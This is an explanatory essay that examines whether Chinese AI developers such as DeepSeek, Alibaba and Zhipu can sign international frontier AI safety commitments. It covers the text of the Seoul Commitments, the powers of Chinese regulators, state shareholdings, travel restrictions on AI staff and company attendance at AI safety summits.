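# Whether Chinese AI companies can sign international AI safety commitments

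## What the commitments ask for, and who oversees Chinese AI companies

International AI safety commitments are promises by AI developers about how they will test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), limit the dangers they find and tell outsiders about both. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies have signed, including three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot have not signed.

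A common explanation is that the Chinese government decides whether companies sign these commitments, and the companies obey. That could be true, but testing it requires knowing what a company agrees to do when it signs and which officials have power over it.

The absences matter because a dangerous model causes harm wherever people can use it. Scott Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, called the lack of Chinese firms a substantial limitation of the Seoul effort, since China is one of the two countries that matter most for frontier development. According to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 in the state newspaper China Daily, China accounted for 24.2 percent of the world's notable models in 2024, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, lag the leading closed models by less than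 a year in some cases. Several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. If an American company withholds a model because it could help someone build a weapon, and a Chinese company then publishes the weights of a comparable one, the American company's restraint has delayed access to that capability by only a few months.

### A declaration, a pledge and a code

Three sorts of document pass for international AI commitments, and they bind different parties.

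In November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed a text on frontier AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories resolve to build a shared understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. They assign developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and monitor harmful capabilities. No company signed the declaration or has obligations under it.

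The Seoul Commitments are pledges made by companies. Governments organized the occasion and announced which companies had signed.

Signing the EU's 2025 Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is one way for a provider of general-purpose AI models to show that it meets the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding.

A Chinese company was able to sign the company pledge at the Seoul summit although its government had not joined the leaders' declaration. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the declaration on 21 May 2024, and *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, does not list China among the parties. Zhipu, a Beijing company, signed the pledge the same day. The lists of parties and signatories do not show whether Zhipu asked Chinese officials beforehand.

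### What a signature does and does not bind a company to

The Seoul Commitments are voluntary. They contain no penalties, appoint no inspectors and give no government the right to enter a company or examine a model. Their only deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, by which each signatory was to publish a safety framework. This document says which risks the company tests for, what levels of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model reaches those levels. A signatory may change its approach as the science develops if it explains the change publicly.

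Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). He added that a voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

He already had reason to be cautious. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four large developers had agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). A larger share of companies kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit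 that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. All twelve were among the twenty signatories. The signatories missing from METR's list included Mistral AI, of France, and the Technology Innovation Institute, of the United Arab Emirates, so failing to publish was not unique to Chinese companies.

Signing creates a public standard that others can hold the company to. Journalists, customers and rival firms can check whether the company's published framework matches its promise, and whether its conduct matches the framework. This scrutiny puts little pressure on a firm unless it sells abroad and cares about its reputation there.

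A company that hasn't signed may still take precautions. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but it published its own risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### The text of the Seoul Commitments

The commitments have a preamble, a few definitions, and eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three "outcomes". The text below follows the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

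Most of the substance falls under Outcome 1, which covers identifying and managing risk. Companies promise to assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work and any results from outside evaluations.

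Under the commitments, each company also sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless something reduces it. The company explains how it chose them, gives specific examples, and checks whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so. For instance, a company might decide that it will not accept a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, and then test for that ability. A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to tell whether it has been breached.

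The company must also say how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or by protecting unreleased weights from theft. It must also describe what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. In their strongest promise, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can bring the risk back below the threshold. They also commit to keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

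Each company sets the thresholds at which it promises to stop, so a developer with a vague or very high threshold could keep the promise for years without ever having to stop. The main check on this is the requirement to explain the thresholds publicly. If a signatory publishes no framework, outsiders have almost nothing to examine.

Under Outcome 2, which concerns accountability inside the firm, companies agree to assign roles and resources to the work and keep their internal governance under review.

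Under Outcome 3, which covers transparency, companies commit to report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risks or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home government or a body it appoints. Companies also commit to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks and the framework. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involves none of these groups can comply by saying so.

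The preamble also lists existing good practices: internal and external red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its faults), work towards sharing information, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images, and public reporting of what a model can and cannot do.

The commitments define a company's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Alibaba or DeepSeek is the Chinese government. Companies should set thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", align those thresholds with international agreements that their home governments have joined, and share with them information that cannot be made public. This gives the Chinese state a larger role than the phrase "international commitment" suggests. Nothing in the text obliges a Chinese signatory to give test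 results or weights to the British, South Korean or US governments, so there is little basis in it for the fear that signing means reporting to foreign governments.

The other definition, of frontier AI, covers only highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, that would let a developer some months behind the leaders argue that it has no frontier model and that the duties do not yet apply to it. On that reading, a Chinese firm in this position could sign without immediately taking on those duties, but it would have to admit publicly that its model lags.

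### The Chinese developers

Nine companies come up repeatedly in discussions of who has signed what.

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models and is a backer of Moonshot.
- Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models and has invested heavily in DeepSeek.
- Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and makes the Ernie models.
- ByteDance, the private company that created TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot.
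- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 for a reasoning model with open weights. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it.
- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- Zhipu, also in Beijing, makes the GLM models and now trades as Z.ai. In early 2025 it ranked third in China by share of the market for language models sold to businesses, according to Singer.
- MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that makes language and video models.
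- 01.AI is a Beijing start-up that the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023.

None of the nine is a ministry's subsidiary. DeepSeek, which has the most recent public record, shows how little a shareholding can reveal about control. It first took outside money in 2026. Its second round raised about 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of some 615.5 billion yuan. *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, in The Information, puts the amount raised at nearly $16 billion. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that state capital supplied 27 percent of the round. DeepSeek has not commented on the amounts. The investors include the state telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom.

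*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the investors in DeepSeek's second funding round have no voting rights. All 31 outside investors hold their stakes through a partnership that owns about 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, and Liang owns 99 percent of the firm that manages the partnership. If the state investors' 27 percent of the money bought 27 percent of the partnership, they gained less than 5 percent of the company from the round. In the first round, one state investor, the national AI industry investment fund, put in roughly 980 million yuan outside the non-voting vehicle that the others used, though that was about 2 percent of the money raised.

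On paper, these state shareholders could not outvote Liang on whether DeepSeek signs a pledge. Officials have far more direct power over the company through the permissions it needs to operate.

### The agencies above them

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, is the agency that matters most to Chinese AI companies from day to day. It wrote most of the country's binding AI rules and enforces them. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company has to register it with the CAC and put the model through a security assessment. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 guide to the agencies on both sides of the planned US–China talks on AI, calls this registration system the main clearance mechanism for generative AI services. The CAC is also close to China's top leadership, since it serves as the office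 of a Communist Party commission under Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff.

The CAC has mostly tested for different risks from the ones the Seoul signatories promised to test for. The policy analyst Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, explains that the CAC built its system around "content security", meaning that AI output should not upset the state's existing controls on online speech. He sees the focus widening over the past two years. In September 2025, two bodies under the CAC published a second version of an AI safety governance framework that deals at length with extreme risks such as loss of human control, and new technical standards are following from it. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on a visit to Shanghai's World AI Conference in mid-2026, found that regulators were still concerned mainly with content and that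 laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. Both accounts could be right if the standards have changed faster than the daily work of approving products. In that case, a Chinese developer can satisfy its regulator completely while doing little of what the Seoul text describes.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) deals with AI as an industry. It co-signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. In April 2026 it led nine other agencies in issuing trial rules on ethics reviews of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). Companies often meet the ministry through its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which writes standards, tests models and organises pledges. In February 2026 CAICT extended its safety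 benchmark to frontier risks, as the newsletter AI Safety in China reported, and in November it led Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and others in a "self-discipline convention" on AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). MIIT also guides the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the consortium behind the domestic AIIA Commitments of December 2024. Chinese companies have more practice making voluntary safety promises with MIIT and its affiliated bodies than with any other part of the state.

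The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in talks on global AI governance, and its arms control department coordinates AI matters across the ministry. That department would be the natural office to have a view on a pledge sponsored by foreign governments. But the Asia Society judges that it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that run domestic AI policy.

The Ministry of Science and Technology sent its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, to Bletchley in 2023. Since a reorganisation that year, it has served as the office of a party commission on science and technology. In that role it advises the leadership on long-term direction and funds national projects. Sheehan finds it less involved in domestic AI regulation than before.

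After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently gave the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, the job of coordinating AI policy between ministries. They never announced this, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works. He warns that parts of his account are informed speculation. The visible sign of this role is the NDRC's place as second-ranking signatory on important AI regulations since mid-2023. People also told Sheehan that the NDRC oversees the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutes that China presents abroad as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

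The Asia Society concludes that no Chinese agency both specialises in judging frontier risks and has authority over all the fields those risks affect. In Sheehan's account of the agencies' roles, none has the task of approving a company's signature on a foreign voluntary pledge. A company that wanted approval before signing might ask the CAC because it controls product registration, MIIT because it already runs the domestic pledges, or the diplomats, and each could give a different answer.

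## How Beijing can steer a company's decision to join

No published Chinese law or rule appears to require a private company to get approval before it signs a foreign voluntary pledge on AI safety. In 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued the main regulation on chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which encourages participation in writing international rules for the technology.

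Other rules limit what a company can do after signing, such as sending controlled technology or data abroad, but don't give officials authority over the signing itself. Outbound investment rules that took effect in July 2026 also restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad in some circumstances, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. A company's lawyer would have to consider these rules before the company promised to share anything with a foreign partner.

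It is hard to be certain that no such rule exists, because Chinese agencies also circulate internal documents that outsiders never see. But companies can't obey a general requirement they don't know about, and Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul Commitments without any publicly known penalty.

Officials can get the decision they want without issuing a rule. An AI developer in China needs permission to launch products, and often wants state funding, state customers and freedom for its staff to travel abroad. The same officials, or their colleagues, decide on all of these. A foreign pledge offers little beyond some international goodwill. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company values that goodwill at 1 and rates the harm from serious trouble with a regulator at 100. If signing carries a one-in-fifty chance of such trouble, the harm is 2 on average, which outweighs the benefit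 of 1. The company should then decline to sign, even though no official has said anything and most likely none would have objected.

### Registration with the CAC

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can use its power over registration to keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. A company applies through the CAC's provincial office and applies again for later products, so a developer that releases products often almost always has some business before the CAC. Under the 2023 measures, regulators can order a company to correct a fault and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

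The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Zhipu warned in a filing that it could not be sure regulators would always find it in compliance with rules that made it a gatekeeper against information the government considers illegal. Failure to comply, the company wrote, "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences".

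Enforcement has since become stricter. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the change to requirements to label AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a September 2026 Gizmodo report that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over their suspected handling of user queries involving Claude, an American model. A company under investigation has a reason to avoid signing a voluntary commitment that the regulator might oppose.

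The power covers only services open to the public. When the measures came out, Teng (2023) reported that the agencies had narrowed an earlier draft to leave out research and development. Jeremy Daum, who runs the blog China Law Translate, took this as a sign that promoting the industry was taking priority over the strictest controls. A laboratory that only did research would have little to fear from registration, but all the large Chinese developers sell to the public.

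Nobody has produced evidence that the CAC ever used registration to influence a company's decision about a foreign pledge. The little evidence available suggests it has not. The agency cleared Zhipu's and MiniMax's chatbots in August 2023, and neither company appears to have lost its registration for later signing the Seoul Commitments. However, an official could punish a signatory by delaying its next application, and outsiders could not tell this from an ordinary delay.

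### Party committees, state shares and state money

Chinese company law requires companies to let the Communist Party set up an organisation inside them and to provide the conditions for its work. Under the party's constitution, any workplace with at least three full party members should have one. Its powers depend on who owns the company. The party committee in a state-owned enterprise discusses and decides major questions, while one in a private company is supposed to carry out the party's policies, see that the company obeys the law, lead the trade union and promote the firm's "healthy development". The party committee at a private company such as Alibaba therefore has no formal vote on whether the company signs a pledge.

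A company's party committee gives the party a way to pass on its views. The committee answers to a higher party body, usually a local one, and its members may include senior managers. A manager who ignored the party's wishes could personally face party discipline. No public account describes a committee at an AI developer discussing the Seoul Commitments, but such a discussion would be hard to detect because the same people might attend both committee and management meetings.

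Shareholdings give the state a more formal say, though a larger stake doesn't always bring more influence. The state investors in DeepSeek put in billions of yuan and got almost no votes. In 2021, a firm backed by a CAC-linked fund bought only 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary but gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. People in the industry call such a stake a golden share. The director can learn of a plan early and object to it, but can't outvote the other two. TikTok has maintained that the stake has no bearing on ByteDance's business outside China.

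In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that a Chinese company's ownership is a poor guide to how much the state controls it. They wrote that large private and state-owned firms resemble each other in the subsidies they receive, their closeness to officials and their role in carrying out state policy. On that view, officials would not need a shareholder vote to stop a company from signing a safety commitment.

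The government can also apply gentler pressure through investment and purchasing. In January 2025 Singer noted a new government AI investment fund of $8.2 billion, and city governments have their own funds. Public bodies also buy AI services. Procurement law lets authorities ban a supplier for misconduct such as bribery or false documents, but it doesn't list signing a foreign pledge as grounds for a ban. However, a public customer can decline to renew a contract, and a fund can decline to join a company's next funding round, without giving a reason.

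Zhipu is the best test of whether signing costs a company state funding. A state pension vehicle had already invested in it when it signed in May 2024. Ten months later, state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in more money. Zhipu is only one company, and officials may have approved its signature in advance, but the later investment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Chinese state punishes every company that joins.

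### Informal guidance

Chinese officials often prefer to steer companies through informal guidance: unpublished advice or instructions with no written rule behind them. Bankers call it "window guidance", from the central bank's habit of telling lenders how much to lend. It might come in a phone call, in a meeting at the ministry, or through an industry association, where an official mentions what the ministry would like to see.

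Informal pressure is more flexible than the other methods because any agency with some power over a company can use it. The company usually can't appeal because there is no formal decision to challenge. It also doesn't know what would happen if it refused, since that depends on which of its other permissions the official can influence. Officials can also deny having given an order.

Informal guidance has extended to AI companies' commercial decisions. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips. No law prohibited the companies from buying the chip.

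Beijing can also encourage companies to sign. According to Singer, working groups of the AIIA, the consortium under MIIT's guidance, made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that joins an AIIA pledge may therefore be getting early practice in obeying a future law, and it also pleases a ministry. The Seoul Commitments offered neither benefit, which could explain why a company signs at home but not abroad, even if no one told it to stay away.

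This kind of guidance leaves no public record, so outsiders learn of it from leaks. The leaks about AI companies mostly concern travel.

### The 2025 advice on travel, and the Paris summit

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States because officials worried they could give away confidential information. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (The Korea Times, 2025), which relays a Reuters summary of the report, attributes it to "people familiar with the matter". According to The Decoder's account of the same report, there was no formal ban, and the instructions came from authorities in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek is based.

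Executives in AI and other sensitive industries such as robotics were advised to avoid travelling to the US and its allies unless absolutely necessary, according to RNZ's (2025) summary of the Journal's report. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, tell officials what they had done and whom they had met. An executive who discussed a safety pledge with British officials would have had to tell Chinese officials about it.

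The many outlets that carried the story all took it from the Journal, so their coverage doesn't make it more reliable. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and no agency published the instruction.

According to the same report, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The Journal's account, as RNZ gives it, does not attribute his decision to Beijing, though people often cite it as evidence that Beijing kept him at home. The account does give that reason in its next example, the founder of another major Chinese AI start-up, who cancelled a trip to the US in 2024 "following instructions from Beijing".

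Officials may still have told Liang not to go. France is a US ally, so the reported advice covered the trip, and the other founder's cancelled trip shows that officials were already giving such instructions in 2024. Liang was also in demand in Beijing. He met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping in the weeks after DeepSeek released the R1 model, and news footage shows him at a symposium for private companies in the capital on 17 February, days after the Paris summit. But he rarely appears in public even in China, and he may not have wanted to spend a week among foreign politicians and journalists.

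CnAISDA, the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes, held its launch event on the sidelines of the Paris summit (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*), so his absence was not part of a Chinese boycott. At most, officials objected to particular people travelling.

Travel advice also can't by itself explain why a company didn't sign, because a company can sign without its founder travelling. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul Commitments on 7 February 2025, three weeks before the Journal's report, when the British government updated its online list of signatories (MLex, 2025).

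### From advice to approval in 2026

Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun to restrict foreign trips by leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, who now needed approval from "relevant authorities" before leaving the country (full article in The Edge Singapore, *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*). Some private-sector engineers already had to report their travel plans, but they generally had not needed permission.

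Authorities decide whose travel to restrict by judging each person's importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. They have told some founders, researchers and executives that they are on the list, but Bloomberg could not establish how many people are affected or which jobs might be added. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies, but applying such restrictions to people at private firms is new.

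Bloomberg's sources were again anonymous. MIIT, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. Bloomberg Law's short version, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), attributes the account to the same unnamed people.

Reports that DeepSeek staff had to hand over their passports have weaker support. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that top engineers at private companies are surrendering their passports to their employers, a practice that supposedly began at DeepSeek earlier in 2026. The article cites Bloomberg's report of 26 May, but that report mentions employers holding passports only at state-owned enterprises, where it is a known practice. A blog post, AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent*, says that High-Flyer, the investment firm DeepSeek grew out of, holds some executives'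 passports. The claim could be true, since an employer that has to prevent unauthorised travel might well collect its staff's passports, but this evidence doesn't confirm it.

Bloomberg reported on September 28 that some executives in AI and chipmaking now needed approval for their spouses and children to go abroad, even briefly. According to a Taiwanese summary of the report, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), this was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether the requirement covered the families of everyone on the list. According to InternetUA, two of Bloomberg's sources knew of agencies telling several specialists that their relatives' trips needed clearance. Officials reportedly plan to add more names to the list.

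A founder on the list needs officials' goodwill for a child to be allowed a holiday in Japan. Although this is unrelated to AI safety, it gives the founder more to lose personally in any quarrel with officials, including one over a pledge.

### The Manus founders

The case of Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, shows how far these powers reach. Its founders started the company in Beijing, then moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. In December, the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and that the start-up would close its operations in China. Chinese authorities soon said they would review the deal, on the grounds that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026).

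In March 2026 the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. Both men lived in Singapore. The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* reports that they could still travel within China and that Meta maintained the transaction had complied fully with the law.

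A month later, the NDRC publicly prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw, as reported in OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). In a one-line statement, it cited Chinese laws and regulations and gave no further reasons.

The order blocking the sale is a documented government instruction, while reports of the exit ban rely on anonymous sources. Neither measure concerned a safety pledge. Selling a whole company to an American rival is a far bigger matter than signing a voluntary text, and Fortune pointed out that Beijing routinely stops people under investigation from leaving the country. Still, other founders will have noticed that a head office in Singapore did not protect Xiao and Ji, and that the authorities intervened after Meta had announced the deal. A company considering a foreign commitment could reasonably conclude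 that officials may still object later, even if they say nothing at first.

### The exit rules of September 2026

China also has a new published rule on travel. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on 31 July that Premier Li Qiang had signed State Council Order No. 841, which took effect on 15 September. In Sinocism's translation, Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has violated "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

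Song and Guan, of the law firm Han Kun, read this narrowly, arguing that a ban on leaving China requires both a violation and a possible danger, so nobody may be kept in the country solely because of their occupation or employer. The authorities must normally give written notice of the facts, the legal basis and how to challenge the decision. They need not do so in matters of national security or criminal investigations, which could easily include disputes over advanced AI. Article 4 sets no fixed maximum length for a technology-related ban.

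On the lawyers' reading, the new rule provides no obvious basis for the reported travel approvals. Song and Guan say that Order 841 creates no general system of exit approval. The people on Bloomberg's list, however, need permission because they are important, even though they have broken no law. Officials might instead rely on the older exit law, which allows central departments to stop citizens whose departure may endanger national security and interests. Or they might rely on no particular provision and simply expect people to obey. Song and Guan note that an employer's approval procedure or custody of a passport is legally different from an exit ban, which border officers enforce, though an engineer whose employer holds their passport still cannot travel abroad.

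The CAC tried to calm the public before the rules took effect, writing online that they targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activities and not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that only actual cases would show outsiders how China used the power. Dylan Loh, of Nanyang Technological University, thought the rules "send a message" that China will act against leaks in sensitive fields. Both remarks appear in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

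The technology provision may not have been used yet. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that analysed the text for businesses, found no implementing rules and no reported use of the provision as of 6 November. The published text of Article 4 does not mention safety pledges, but it could cover a signatory that discussed model weights or unpublished techniques with a foreign partner, if those were under export control.

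### Do officials decide, or do companies guess?

All this could mean either that officials approve or refuse each decision to join an international commitment, or that companies guess what officials would want and stay cautious, so the question never reaches a ministry.

Travel controls are the best argument that Chinese AI companies need official approval to sign. Officials already decide case by case whether a particular engineer may attend a conference, so it would be a small step for them to decide whether the engineer's company may sign a document there. Case-by-case approval would also be consistent with the few signatures that exist, since officials could have approved those.

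But the travel instructions leaked to three news outlets in under two years, and no comparable leak describes an instruction about a safety pledge. This is only modest evidence that Beijing gave no such instruction, because reporters care more about travel restrictions than about voluntary commitments. Sheehan's account of the ministries adds to that evidence, since he identifies no agency responsible for approving such pledges.

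The second reading has a long history in the study of Chinese censorship. Perry Link's *The Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2002) compared the state to a huge snake coiled overhead. It seldom moves, and it doesn't need to say exactly what is forbidden, because everyone beneath it adjusts their behaviour. Vague rules make this work better than clear ones, since people who don't know exactly what is forbidden avoid anything that might be. Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist, has found that Chinese leaders often use deliberately ambiguous directives alongside clear permissions and prohibitions. A foreign pledge on frontier AI falls in the ambiguous zone, because officials have neither banned it nor encouraged companies to sign.

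Several scholars believe that outsiders exaggerate how much Beijing controls from the centre. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg (1988), in *Policy Making in China*, studied energy decisions and found that authority below the top leaders was so divided that ministries and provinces had to bargain over almost everything. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *High Wire*, described a similar pattern in the regulation of Chinese technology companies, in which leaders delegate to agencies and often learn of problems late, the agencies protect their territory, and the companies lobby them. These accounts suggest that Beijing is seldom a single decision-maker with a view on every company's correspondence.

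CnAISDA is an example from AI safety. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, Singer and colleagues concluded that it grew out of years of effort by well-connected experts, not a plan handed down by the leadership. The experts included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. CnAISDA's exact relationship to the government was still unclear when they wrote, although its leaders credibly claimed official support. The experts succeeded partly because their project suited the government's wish to take part in global discussions. An AI company with weaker political connections would find it harder to act first and obtain support afterwards.

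Divided authority doesn't necessarily make it easier for a company to sign. If the CAC, MIIT and the foreign ministry could each object but none could give final approval, a cautious company would have more reason to do nothing than if one office had full authority and responded to its inquiries. Even if central control is weaker than foreigners imagine, as the scholars argue, companies may still behave as if it were strong.

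The evidence on the Seoul Commitments does not show whether Beijing influenced which Chinese companies joined. The commitments' creators approached Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer wrote that the companies' absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest", but he did not report what they replied. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in the same update as the American companies Nvidia and Magic, so their shared joining date probably reflects when the British government revised its web page rather than a common clearance in Beijing.

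The people who sent the invitations could do most to settle the question. If several companies replied that they had to consult a ministry and later refused, that would support the approval reading. If they didn't answer, or their lawyers raised objections that no official had made, that would support the second reading. A former employee could describe what happened inside a company, but a ministry's written refusal would be stronger evidence. Listed companies' disclosures are another possible source, because a company that needed state approval for its international commitments would have reason to tell its shareholders.

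The timing of later signatures would also help show whether companies need official approval or are guessing what Beijing will accept. If they need approval, companies with the same regulator should start signing at about the same time, soon after a change in official policy, regardless of how much business they do abroad. If they are guessing, the companies with the most foreign customers should sign first, and the others should wait to see whether those companies face any consequences. A company that signed without consulting officials, and later said so, would show that approval was not compulsory. So far, none of the three Chinese signatories has said publicly whether it consulted officials.

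## Which Chinese companies attended the international meetings

Chinese AI companies took part in the early international safety summits, so Beijing did not keep them out of the talks altogether. Alibaba and Tencent were on the British government's list for the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Tencent took part in the second, in Seoul. Attendance at the later summits is harder to document. In September 2026, Reuters reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been invited to address the UN Security Council, but neither appears to have spoken.

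In the table, "unknown" marks a gap in the record and does not mean that nobody came.

| Meeting | Chinese companies invited | Attended | Spoke | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Alibaba, Tencent | Both on the official list | Unknown | Present; signed the declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Tencent; others unknown | Tencent; Zhipu unconfirmed | Unknown | Present at the ministers' meeting; signed neither government text |
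| Paris, February 2025 | DeepSeek's founder; others unknown | DeepSeek's founder declined; others unknown | Unknown | Present; signed the closing statement |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Endorsed the closing declaration; delegation unknown |
| UN Security Council, 23 September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and others, according to one anonymous source | None reported | None reported | Present and spoke; a briefing, with nothing to sign |

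### Bletchley

Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, are on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees for the Bletchley summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Two days before the summit opened, Reuters reported that representatives of all three would attend with Wu Zhaohui, the science vice-minister, and representatives of the foreign ministry. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) also named Tencent in its partial list of attendees.

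The British government last updated its list on 31 October, the day before the summit began, so the list shows who had accepted, not who attended. It names organisations but not the people they sent, so readers can't tell whether a company sent its chief scientist or a lobbyist.

It is unclear from Reuters' wording whether Alibaba and Tencent travelled in Wu's delegation or as separate guests of the British. If they were in the delegation, his ministry probably had a say in who went, and their presence would be better evidence of what Beijing wanted than of what the companies wanted. The British list has them under their own names, but a host would probably do that in either case.

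China did not have access to the whole summit. Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, called China's presence important because it was a "major AI power". But he told Bloomberg Television that like-minded countries would hold some sessions together and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" them. Both remarks appear in Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023). The Communist Party newspaper linked the second remark to earlier reports that Britain had considered excluding Chinese delegates from half the sessions for fear of spying, a fear it called unfounded. Wu did speak at the opening plenary, and his delegation joined discussions on AI safety.

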